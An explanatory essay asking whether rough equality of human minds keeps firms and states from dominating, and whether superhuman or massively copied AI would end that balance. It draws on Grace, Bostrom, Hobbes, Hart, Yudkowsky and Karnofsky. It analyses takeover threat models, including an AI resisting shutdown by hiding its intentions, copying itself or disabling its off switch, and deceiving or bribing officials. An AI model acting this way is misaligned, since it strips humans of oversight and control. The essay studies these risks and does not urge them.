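# Does rough equality between human minds keep powerful organizations in check, and would advanced AI end it?

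## The puzzle of powerful organizations and the argument from similar minds

Firms and states can do things that no single person can. A large manufacturer designs and builds airliners, and a state runs courts, schools and an army at the same time. In that sense both have long been more capable than any human being, yet no firm or state has subdued all the others. This interests writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because some of them expect AI systems more capable than people to succeed where organizations have not. One explanation is that every organization so far has consisted of human beings, whose abilities are similar, and that each additional person contributes less. If so, the balance among organizations depends on a rough equality that AI could end. Others think the balance depends on something else, such as law, trade or the spread of ideas, in which case very capable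 machines might matter less, or matter for different reasons.

### The corporation in place of the AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gave the puzzle its best-known form in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) She began by laying out the three steps of the usual case for expecting catastrophe. First, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning they act to bring about particular outcomes. Second, those outcomes will probably be terrible for people, because nobody knows how to specify a good goal precisely or how to instil it in a machine. Third, systems with bad goals could take control of the future from humans, either quickly, through an overwhelming technology or strategy, or slowly, by gathering money and influence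 faster than people can.

Grace then replaced "AI" with "corporation" in the argument and found that nearly all of it still applied. Goal-directed behaviour is profitable, so the market should favour firms that have it. A firm whose sole objective is revenue might prosper for some time before it gained enough influence to do society blatant harm. Nobody knows how to give a corporation a specific goal and be sure that it keeps to it. Corporations also have far more intelligence at their disposal than one person, so they should gradually gain power and resources. This implies that corporations will wreck the world or take it over. Grace accepts that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but hardly anyone considers those problems a threat to human survival. The argument proves too much, because it predicts a catastrophe from corporations that has not happened.

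She foresaw the obvious replies: corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in; they are not smart enough; or they are not coherent enough, because their staff pull in different directions. Any of these may be true, but each depends on a property that the three-step argument didn't mention. Anyone who relies on such a property has to add it to the argument and then show that AI systems differ from corporations in that respect. The substitution therefore shows that the standard case is missing a premise, but gives no direct evidence that AI is safe. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), which Grace wrote with Nathan Young, still lists the lack of an explanation for corporations among the counterarguments.

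However, corporations may be the wrong test. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the American and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any company, and that their record is less reassuring. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized great power and brought disaster on large numbers of people. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever. The reply calls it plausible, though not probable, that technological and economic change could end both of those trends. It also suggests that companies have a good record partly because of states, which would not let a company keep nuclear weapons and might weaken one that threatened to become a rival.

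This narrows the puzzle to explaining *rough parity*, a state in which no actor can overpower the others combined, though some are stronger than others. Organizations' good behaviour doesn't need explaining, because they have plainly done enormous harm. The opposite of rough parity is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete domination. *Competitive checks* stand between the two. They are the limits an organization meets because rivals can resist it, outdo it or combine against it.

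### In what sense a firm is superhuman

Comparing a firm with an AI system means treating the firm as a *collective agent*, a group that counts as one actor with its own aims and abilities. Philosophers disagree about how literally to take this. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes both camps. One holds that a corporation is an agent in its own right, over and above the agency of its members. The other replies that only individuals have conscious minds that can hold beliefs and intentions, so talk of what a company wants is "as-if" talk, useful for describing its conduct or for applying the law to it. The puzzle doesn't depend on which camp is right, because a company that behaves as though it wanted its competitor's customers has the same effect on the competitor either way.

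People often claim that groups are already superhuman, and in a weak sense this is clearly correct. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* observes that a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) remarks that human law has dealt for centuries with entities of superhuman capability, namely corporations and governments. The economist Glen Weyl goes further in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), saying that superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies and religions because they have capabilities that individual humans lack. But by that standard, even a small team that can answer more questions than any of its members would count as superintelligent.

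The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a higher bar in *Superintelligence* (2014). He reserves the word for minds far better than the ablest living people at a wide range of general mental tasks, and he distinguishes three forms:

- *Speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster, by several orders of magnitude. A mind running ten thousand times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
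- *Collective superintelligence* consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any cognitive system existing today.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom's yardstick is the gap between humans and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees: a mind of this sort would stand at least as far above people as people stand above those animals.

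A firm comes closest to the collective form of superintelligence. Bostrom says groups do well on problems that can be split into parts for different people to solve in parallel and check independently, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, a firm lacks superhuman speed, because no number of programmers will write an operating system in one minute. It also lacks superhuman quality, because ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. A firm is often slower than its own staff. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of a shoplifter taking chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but any cleverness the company as a whole contributes went into its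 procedures months or years earlier.

No present-day firm meets Bostrom's threshold for collective superintelligence. He defines the threshold relative to the performance of the early twenty-first century, and says that a 50% rise in world population would fall well short of it. His example of something that would meet it is "MegaEarth", a planet with our technology and a million times our population, including 700,000 living geniuses of the rank of Newton or Einstein. That firms fall short follows from his definition, and it does not answer Grace's question. A bid for domination would need work such as designing weapons, making goods and moving supplies. These tasks divide well among many people, and organizations are already far better at them than any individual.

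### The argument from similar minds

One candidate for the missing premise runs as follows.

1. An organization's abilities come from its members: how able they are, and how many of them work together.
2. The members of one organization are about as able as the members of another.
3. Each added member contributes less than the one before.
4. So no organization outstrips the rest combined.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, appealed to something close to premise 2 in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He noted that a company's rivals, allies and regulators are all made up of humans who think at the same speed and at least as well.

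People usually support premise 2 with *near-equality*, the claim that differences in cognitive ability between people are small compared with the range of possible minds. Grace, for one, doubts that human abilities are as close together as this suggests. Even if near-equality is true, it doesn't establish premise 2, because a difference that is tiny on the scale from mouse to superintelligence can still decide every game of chess between two people. Premise 2 could also be true even if people differed enormously. Two organizations that each recruit a hundred thousand people from similar populations will end up with similar mixtures of talent, unless one of them can get most of the best people.

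The *diminishing returns* in premise 3 result partly from *diseconomies of scale*, costs that rise faster than an organization's size, such as those of communication and internal conflict. Bostrom mentions bureaucratic inefficiency, employees' divergent interests and the difficulty of keeping trade secrets.

A formula makes it easier to see what each premise contributes. It is an illustration and not an estimate:

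capability = *q* × *N*^*a*

Here *q* is the quality of each mind, *N* is the number of minds, and the exponent *a* measures how well their efforts add up. Doubling the staff doubles capability when *a* is 1, but less than doubles it when *a* is below 1.

Under premise 2, *q* is the same everywhere, so it cancels out when two firms are compared and only their sizes matter. With *a* = 0.5, a firm with ten times the staff of its rival is about 3.2 times as capable (the square root of 10). With *a* = 1, it is ten times as capable.

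Suppose a firm of 10,000 people competes with ten firms of 1,000. At *a* = 0.5, the large firm scores 100 and each small one about 32. If the small firms' efforts add, they total about 316; if the small firms merge, they score 100, the same as the large firm. At *a* = 2, returns would increase with size, and the large firm would be ten times as capable as all ten rivals added together. The rivals could then match it only by merging. Diminishing returns thus protect scattered actors against a concentrated one, but only if the scattered actors cooperate, because even at *a* = 0.5 the large firm is about three times as strong as any single rival and could take them on one at a time.

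The conclusion in step 4 therefore needs two further assumptions. The first is that no organization already contains most of the world's minds, and the second is that the others can combine against one that becomes threatening. The first has mostly held in human history, since even the most populous states govern less than a fifth of humanity. The second depends on politics, and similarity between minds does not guarantee it.

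### What quality would break and what copying would break

Superhuman quality breaks premise 2. If one organization has minds of quality 10 while everyone else has minds of quality 1, then at *a* = 0.5 its 10,000 minds match a million ordinary ones, because 10 × 100 equals 1 × 1,000. Matching minds that are *k* times better takes *k*^(1/*a*) times as many people. For minds ten times better, that is ten times as many people when *a* = 1, a hundred times as many when *a* = 0.5 and ten thousand times as many when *a* = 0.25. The same diminishing returns that limit a large human organization also make it harder for a crowd of humans to offset an advantage in quality.

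The formula may even overestimate what large groups can do, since it assumes that enough people can always make up for a lack of quality. Bostrom doubts this. He suggests that an office full of literary hacks would not produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, and some problems may be too interconnected to divide into parts that people can check separately, so that no value of *N* is large enough to solve them.

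*Copying* means running more instances of one trained AI system. Computing power limits the number of copies, whereas hiring and training limit the growth of a human firm. Copying could undermine the argument in two ways, even if the system's quality is not superhuman. First, an organization could run a very large number of copies. If *a* stays at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in copies still brings a tenfold increase in capability. This would leave Premise 3 intact but break the assumption that no organization can gather most of the world's minds. Second, copying could raise *a*. Bostrom expects a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, to avoid the coordination problems of human groups. For an organization of 10,000, raising *a* from 0.5 to 1 would increase the score from 100 to 10,000 without adding any members.

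Identical minds may also make identical mistakes, which would lower the exponent. A team's *effective team size* is the number of independent contributors whose pooled answers would carry as much information as the team's. A thousand copies that all get the same questions wrong could have an effective team size close to one on tasks where the team is meant to catch errors. The overlap matters much less on tasks that consist of a lot of separate work, such as reading a million documents.

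### Three kinds of parity

"Parity" can describe the relation between individual people, between organizations, or between humans and AI systems. The argument from similar minds is that parity between individuals implies parity between organizations, but either can exist without the other. An empire is far more powerful than a village, even though its people are no more able. Two firms can be evenly matched even though each has a few brilliant engineers and many mediocre ones.

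Parity between humans and AI systems is a separate matter from parity between organizations. Suppose that minds of quality 10 became available to every organization at about the same time through *diffusion*, the spread of ideas, skills and technology from leaders to followers. The higher *q* would then cancel out of every comparison, just as human quality does now, and firms and states could remain as evenly balanced as before. Unaided people would still be far weaker than the machines. It is less clear how far people with good tools would lag. Grace argues that the fair comparison is with humans using the best AI tools of the day, so the human side changes as the tools improve. But organizations that all run on AI could stay balanced against each other for a long time while the people inside them lost any means of checking the systems that did the work.

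## The view that the balance rests on similar minds and would end above human level

Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, political philosophers explained why nobody rules everybody by pointing to how similar human beings are. They wrote about individual people, not organizations, and by equality they mostly meant that no one can dominate the others.

### Equality as the inability to dominate

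The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes acknowledged in *Leviathan* (1651) that some people are stronger or quicker-witted than others, but he thought the differences were too small overall for anyone to claim a benefit that others could not claim just as well. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". He thought minds were even more equal than bodies, because prudence is only experience, and people gain equal experience in equal time of whatever they apply themselves to. He also cited the fact that almost everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, which he considered the usual sign of an equal division.

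Hobbes reached this result by setting aside science, his term for the skill of reasoning from general rules. He said that very few people have this skill, and only in a few things, but it is one of the abilities in which an advanced AI would be most likely to excel. His point about prudence also assumes that everyone thinks at the same speed. A mind that ran ten thousand times faster than a brain would do ten thousand years of thinking in one calendar year, so equal time would no longer give equal experience.

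Hobbes thought equality led to war rather than peace. People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so two who want the same thing become enemies. Each does best to strike first and keep subduing others until no remaining power can endanger him. Everyone has the same reason to do this, so the result is a war of all against all. For Hobbes, equality explains why no individual wins that war, and it is also why he wanted a single power strong enough to overawe everyone.

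In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but strictly speaking we would owe them no justice, and they could hold no property against us. Society "supposes a degree of equality", so he concluded that we would simply command and they would obey, with only our compassion and kindness to restrain us. People who fear superhuman AI expect a similar relation, with humans as the weaker side.

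Hume's real-life examples complicate this view. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine themselves in this position, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. Yet the two peoples belonged to one species, and their similar minds did not prevent conquest, because the Europeans had the advantage in weapons, disease and organization. In his second example, the weaker side had means other than force. Hume thought that men's united strength could have kept women in subjection everywhere, but that women commonly broke up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion. This was a rosy view, since a wife's property at the time mostly passed to her husband.

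The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart treated the same fact, which he called "approximate equality", as a foundation of law in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). People differ in strength and even more in intellect, but no individual is powerful enough to dominate the others for more than a short time without co-operation, and "even the strongest must sleep at times." Hart stressed that this only happens to be true. Some people might have been immensely stronger than the rest and needed less sleep, and they would have had much to gain from aggression and little from mutual restraint. Punishment would then fail, because lawbreakers could be stronger than the law's supporters. The weak would seek the protection of the strong on any terms they could get, and rival strong men would live in an uneasy peace.

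John Rawls later made rough equality one of his "circumstances of justice", the conditions that make human cooperation possible and necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, these include people's rough similarity in mental and physical faculties, their vulnerability to the united force of others, and a moderate scarcity of resources. For Rawls too, the similarity matters because it keeps anyone from dominating the rest.

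None of this carries over directly to organizations, as Hart saw. States consist of approximately equal people, yet they have differed vastly in strength, and he thought this had made organized sanctions between them impossible. In the formula *q* × *N*^*a*, similar minds make the quality *q* about the same for every state, but the number *N* still differs. China has roughly 2,000 times as many people as Luxembourg, which at *a* = 0.5 would make it about 45 times as capable, so something other than similar minds must explain Luxembourg's survival. Hart wondered whether atomic weapons might correct the imbalance once every state had them, but they would do so by making states equally vulnerable, whatever the ability of their citizens.

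Approximate equality may still limit organizations from the inside. Hart's strong man fails without co-operation, and a company or state cannot act at all unless its members co-operate. A dictator needs soldiers and clerks, many of them about as clever as he is, and any of them may desert, leak secrets or plot against him.

### What an AI would have that a company lacks

Yudkowsky's page on Arbital says that companies are limited from inside, as well as by equally able rivals and regulators, because their managers and staff have interests of their own. Even a tobacco company, he remarks, consists of people who might refuse to let it turn them into paperclips. He is alluding to the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

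Yudkowsky also argues that strategy, unlike airliner design, can't be split up among thousands of people. He likens it to the board game Go, where a huge company could do little better than field its best player. Companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee, and an outsider can often see a better plan than the one a company is following. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, pool many people's forecasts, but nobody knows how to pool strategic judgement.

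If he is right about strategy, the case that the balance rests on similar minds becomes much stronger. The exponent *a* for strategic work would be close to zero, so results would depend almost entirely on the quality of the best minds rather than the number of people. A giant company and a small ministry would plan about equally well, because both would rely on a few human minds. A larger organization would have more factories and soldiers but would be no more cunning, and its rivals could usually understand what it was trying to do.

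For the same reason, it would be almost impossible to offset a superior strategist by adding more people. At *a* = 0.05, matching one mind ten times better would take 10^20 ordinary people, nearly a billion times as many as have ever lived. The figure itself means little, because nobody has a scale on which one strategist is "ten times better" than another. But the less strategic ability adds up across people, the more the balance depends on nobody having a much better strategist.

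Yudkowsky then lists several "potential" differences between a corporation and a paperclip maximizer. These are hypotheses about what an AI could do, and they affect different parts of the argument that the balance rests on similar minds.

A company cannot gain serial speed, the speed at which one mind can take one step of thought after another, by hiring. An AI might think and act faster than people or companies can react. That would break the premise that the members of different organizations are about equally able. It would also make it harder for other organizations to unite against the AI, since alliances need meetings, drafts and votes. During six months of negotiation, a system running at a thousand times human speed could do the equivalent of 500 years of human thinking about its reply.

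But faster thought doesn't make concrete set or cells divide sooner. If a project needs *W* years of human thinking and *P* years of physical work, one after the other, a mind running *s* times as fast as a human takes *W*/*s* + *P* years. A four-year weapons project that is half thinking and half building still takes more than two years, however large *s* is. Speed therefore matters most in work such as programming, trading or persuasion, where little has to happen in the physical world between thoughts.

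An AI could also put additional computing power into one large mind. A company that wants more brainpower has to hire more people, who must then communicate in words. Yudkowsky suggests that some problems need one big brain with fast internal communication, and that an AI could grow to the size they require. The premise of diminishing returns would not cover this case, because it concerns added members, and the extra computing power would raise *q* without changing *N*. Enlarging a single mind might also bring diminishing returns, though, and Yudkowsky does not show that it wouldn't.

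A company also can't rewrite its employees' brains. It can only reorganize its employees, which in Yudkowsky's view tends to create more bureaucracy. An AI could improve the algorithms it runs on, and the improved system would be better at finding the next improvement. Two organizations might then start with equally good systems and end up with one far more capable than the other. The size of the gap depends on what Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive investment. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, the leader slows down and the other organization has time to catch up.

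His remaining claim about ability is that an AI could use tactics no human has imagined. Companies surprise people too, but a rival's planners might think of the same tactics unless the company's researchers know some secret fact. A much better mind would undermine the assumption that others can stop a threat by combining against it, because they might outnumber it and still guard the wrong thing. This claim is the hardest to test, since nobody can list the strategies that people have overlooked.

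He adds that an AI could run perfectly coordinated copies of itself without being superhuman in quality. A paperclip maximizer would also aim to kill everyone who could oppose it. That is a difference in aims, not ability, but it matters for the inner limit on organizations because such a system has no soldiers or clerks who would object to their own destruction.

### How a lead becomes decisive

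Because rivals may acquire superhuman systems too, an organization gains a decisive strategic advantage only if its lead lasts long enough to use.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the time gap between the leading project and its nearest rival with the time an AI takes to go from about human level to far beyond it. If the change takes hours or days, it will probably be over before a second project begins its own, and the leader may be able to take complete control. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

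Yudkowsky's Arbital page has an example in which the second project is two months behind the first. If the quality of each project's system doubles every year, that lead makes the first project's system about 12% better than its rival's. If quality doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes it about sixteen times better. Two months is a short lead by the standards of human competition, and it gives a large advantage only if improvement is very fast.

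Even a system sixteen times better might begin with little money and no army. Yudkowsky expects strongly superhuman thought to overcome these disadvantages quickly. His examples are an AI that works out how proteins fold and designs its own organisms, one that develops nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules), and one that learns to manipulate people with superhuman skill. Such an AI could stop bargaining. People often cooperate because they will meet again and could punish each other later, but a machine has no such reason to cooperate with someone it can take apart.

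The protein example has since partly come true. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It changed biology without giving DeepMind power over anyone. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool whose makers published how it works, while he had in mind a general agent that would use such knowledge for its own ends.

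Bostrom discusses a case that comes closer to a decisive lead, the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them to take over the world. He suggests several reasons why people in such a position might hold back, including moral scruples, dislike of risk and the difficulty of acting as one. An AI might have none of these. The episode also shows that organizations made up of similar minds can get years ahead of each other in a crucial technology. Other countries could not yet build the bomb, so something other than equal ability prevented American domination in those years.

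In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) consider a conflict between humans and superintelligent AI nearly inevitable, and expect the AI to win as easily as chess programs now beat the best human players. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their main thesis is that anyone who builds superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe ways a disembodied intelligence in a computer might kill everyone, in response to the objection that it could not.

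Chess is a favourable example for Yudkowsky and Soares. The players begin with equal forces, see the whole board and obey fixed rules, so the better thinker starts at no disadvantage. With a large enough handicap in pieces, a person can beat even the strongest program. In a conflict with AI, humanity would start with nearly all the material resources, from armies to power stations. But a superintelligence might invent new weapons, which has no equivalent in chess. So we can't learn from chess how large a material disadvantage superior thinking could overcome. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle whether an AI whose goals conflict with people's would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

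The gap could also open without a sudden race between projects. In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard says that all natural humans can learn the same languages and share the same daily skills. But if people could buy larger artificial brains, or the services of more intelligent machines, he says the rich would become more intelligent and their intelligence would make them richer. Eventually the most intelligent would speak languages that others could never learn, and most people would lose any say in social decisions.

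The loop works only if greater intelligence raises the *rate* of return on people's wealth, not just their income. If everyone earns 5% a year, a person who starts twice as rich as another stays twice as rich. If the richer person earns 10% and the poorer one 5%, the ratio grows from 2 to about 3.2 in ten years and about 8 in thirty. In this version, human owners may remain in charge of their machines throughout, but equality between people ends.

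### Equal ability or equal vulnerability

These arguments all concern ability, but Hobbes's remark about the weakest and the strongest shows that anyone can kill anyone, not that people are equally strong. That kind of equality could survive a very large difference in intelligence, and it could also disappear without one.

Scholars disagree about how equal Hobbes thought people were. *Equality and Unsociability* (2023) takes him to mean that adults in the state of nature really had roughly equal powers. Mathias Risse (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, describes a different reading, in which people are not equal by nature but natural law requires them to acknowledge one another as equals, because open disagreement about who is superior leads to endless conflict. Hobbes called a breach of this rule pride. His earlier work *De Cive* supports this reading. In the chapter *Of the other Lawes of Nature*,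 he writes that even if men are unequal, peace requires them to esteem each other as equals, because they are likely to fight for dominion.

If equality has always been partly a convention among unequal people, then a wider inequality need not destroy it, which counts against the view that minds above human level would end the balance automatically. But the stronger party accepts the convention because the weaker one would otherwise fight, and the fight would harm both. A mind that had nothing to fear from a fight would lose that reason to accept it. So whether the balance rests on similar minds or on convention, much depends on what people could still do to the AI.

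If an AI runs in a single data centre where the staff can cut the power, the least capable person with access to the switch could stop it, however intelligent it is. By Hobbes's test, it has not escaped equality. The formula *q* × *N*^*a* leaves this out because it measures what an actor can do, not how easily others can disable it. People might be able to bargain with such a system or direct it safely.

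An off switch could also give an AI a motive to attack. In Hobbes's account, people strike first because they are vulnerable. An AI that expected its operators to shut it down, and whose goals required it to keep running, would have the same reason to strike first. It might hide its intentions, copy itself to other computers or disable the switch. An off switch protects people only while the system cannot get around it, and a more capable system would have more ways to do so.

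Secret machination would have little chance against an AI that runs in many places, never sleeps and can read the messages in which people would plan an attack. Stopping one copy would achieve almost nothing unless the attackers reached the others at about the same time. Confederacy would still be possible, since governments could openly order data centres to close and grid operators could cut off their electricity. But they would have to agree to do it, and the AI might be able to deceive, bribe or frighten some of them. Hart mentions animals whose shells make them virtually immune to attack by their own kind, and says that if people became invulnerable to one another, an obvious reason for the rule against killing would vanish.

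Yudkowsky's view holds only if a sufficiently intelligent system can get from the first of these situations to the second. That takes hardware, electricity and repairs, which people now provide. While the system depended on people for these, it would have to keep enough of them willing to help, or deceived, however intelligent it was. Once it no longer needed people, they would be in the position of Hume's imagined creatures, and their safety would depend on whether the machine had anything like compassion.

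## The view that copying human-level minds would be enough

Yudkowsky's argument requires a mind far better than any person's. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs with ordinary human ability would be dangerous enough in large numbers. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he mentions superintelligence only briefly and focuses on AI that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, without being fundamentally cleverer than people. In the formula *q* × *N*^*a*, his scenario keeps *q* at the human level and increases *N* until the copies rival the human population.

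### Karnofsky's arithmetic

The argument depends on AI systems costing much more to train than to run. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft far more to develop than it costs one customer to use. When training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run copies of the finished system.

He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecast AI progress partly from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication) and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. The rest is division:

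10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

10^16 ÷ (3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 320 million years

The computation that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky chose inputs to suit a system that arrives around 2036, which he considered fairly soon. He assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate. Substituting only that estimate would cut the total to about 30 million, but he says that using her central estimates for every input would give more copies than his own inputs do.

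Several hundred million copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the American armed forces. At *a* = 0.5, an organization with a thousand times as many minds as its rival is about 32 times as capable.

The world's roughly five billion people of working age would outnumber 300 million copies sixteen to one. If those people all acted as one organization, they would be about four times as capable as the copies at *a* = 0.5. Karnofsky expects the copies to close this gap, since they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had. He assumes that the copies would act together, and he thinks they could then defeat the combined forces of the whole world. The number of AI systems that could exist does not determine whether those with different owners would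 act together.

### The same sum with 2025 figures

The calculation can now be repeated for existing systems. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the growth of AI, the largest known training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that running OpenAI's GPT-5 took 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token, a word or piece of a word.

It is harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which would be 0.8 to 8 million over an eight-hour day.

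With values near the middle of these ranges, 300 billion FLOP per token and 2.5 million tokens per day, the comparison looks like this:

| | Karnofsky's assumptions for about 2036 | 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to train the system | 10^30 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Computation per eight-hour day of human work | 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP | 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Years of full-time work that the training computation could supply | 1.4 billion | 2.7 million |

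Karnofsky's 300 million copies count as 1.4 billion workers here because they run day and night, while a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. The 2025 column combines one company's training run with another company's model. It also assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train one, which is probably too optimistic, and it counts only work that GPT-5 could do. The extremes of the ranges give 0.4 million to 83 million years of work.

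Nearly all of the difference between the columns comes from the training run, which was 2,000 times smaller than the one Karnofsky imagined. His running cost was within a factor of four of the 2025 value. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach the size Karnofsky imagined in a little under five years, well before 2036.

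However, the hardware a company uses to run its models is now a better guide to how many copies it can run than a single training run is. OpenAI's hardware for running models could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day in 2025, which over a year is seven times the computation used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI used this capacity and ChatGPT's usage to estimate that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its models could do, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

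Later estimates for the whole world are much higher. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on leading models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model, and it may do more or less in an hour than a person. Even so, hardware for hundreds of millions of workers now looks likely much sooner than Karnofsky assumed. That hardware will belong to many owners, whereas his calculation assumed that a single owner had all the copies.

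### Computing power as the limit

Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate of what each copy would require. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) to run its models, or about one chip for every 15 digital workers. The largest known AI data centre, Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, so at the same ratio it could run about 10 million digital workers. It cost $35 billion and draws about 1.1 gigawatts, so each worker would need $3,500 of equipment and buildings and about 110 watts of electricity.

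Three hundred million such workers would need about thirty data centres of this size, which would cost roughly a trillion dollars. Epoch AI says that the world's yearly capital spending on AI is already approaching that amount. These figures depend on the 7 million estimate, which is extremely uncertain, but they suggest that Karnofsky's population would be physically possible, though extremely expensive.

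A company can't get all the chips it wants immediately just by spending more. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and specialized packaging, and Epoch AI found that four chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. A company that wanted ten times as many copies next year would have to outbid other buyers or wait for new factories. Still, supply is growing far faster than any human workforce could. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Better chips and software can add to this growth. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents rose much faster than raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

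The developer of the first human-level system would probably begin with a minority of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI computing power in 2025. The developer could rent more, but if a copy could earn more than its hardware cost to rent, everyone with access to the system would want to run more copies, and they would bid up the rent until the profit disappeared. The developer would keep its advantage only while others lacked a comparable system to run on their own chips.

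Early copies might also need much more computation than Karnofsky assumed. Recent models often do better when they generate more tokens before answering, so the first system to match people at every remote job might do so only by generating a very large number of them. If each copy needed a thousand times the computation he allowed for, there would be 300,000 copies instead of his 300 million. The shortage might not last long. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, and a thousandfold reduction at that rate would take less than three years.

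### What copying changes besides number

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems. He gave the essay a 25% chance of being roughly right. It builds on a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that companies consist of people, who can't be copied, so a company can't reproduce whatever made it successful.

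The difficulty of copying skilled people may also explain why powerful organizations stay in check. A company may be much better than its rivals at one time and place, but it can't open a hundred branches with the same engineers, managers and habits. It has to hire new people, who take years to learn the work and may never become as good as the founders. The founders also get old, and some leave.

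An AI company could copy its best engineer as many times as its computers allowed, and each copy would have all the engineer's skill and knowledge of the company's systems. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy of the team a different project. The company could spend heavily on training one system, because the cost would be spread over thousands of copies. Patel suggests giving each copy the equivalent of doctorates in every relevant field.

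Copying minds could give rival organizations different mixtures of talent, even if no copy were better than the best living person. One organization could staff itself entirely with copies of its best employee, while another still had the usual mixture. Their average *q* would then differ, although their highest *q* would not.

Patel also expects copying to transform management. The chief executive of Google can't read every customer's complaint or check every engineer's work, and employees may care more about their own careers than about the company. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all the middle managers and carry out one plan. They could report what they learned to a central system, which would combine it and pass it on to the other copies. Less miscommunication and internal conflict would mean a higher *a* in the formula.

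Patel does not think one giant company would necessarily result. A company learns from its profits and losses in the market whether its plans work, and one that planned everything internally could drift away from what customers want. He expects rivalry to depend more on private data and inventions, because any company with the money could run plenty of capable AI workers. He also sees a new conflict of interest between the AI managers, who would know nearly everything about the company, and its human shareholders, who would know almost nothing and so might struggle to control it.

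### Shared aims and how they could fail

Patel's company depends on its copies wanting the same thing. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how this might happen with emulations, programs that would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He used *superorganism* to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

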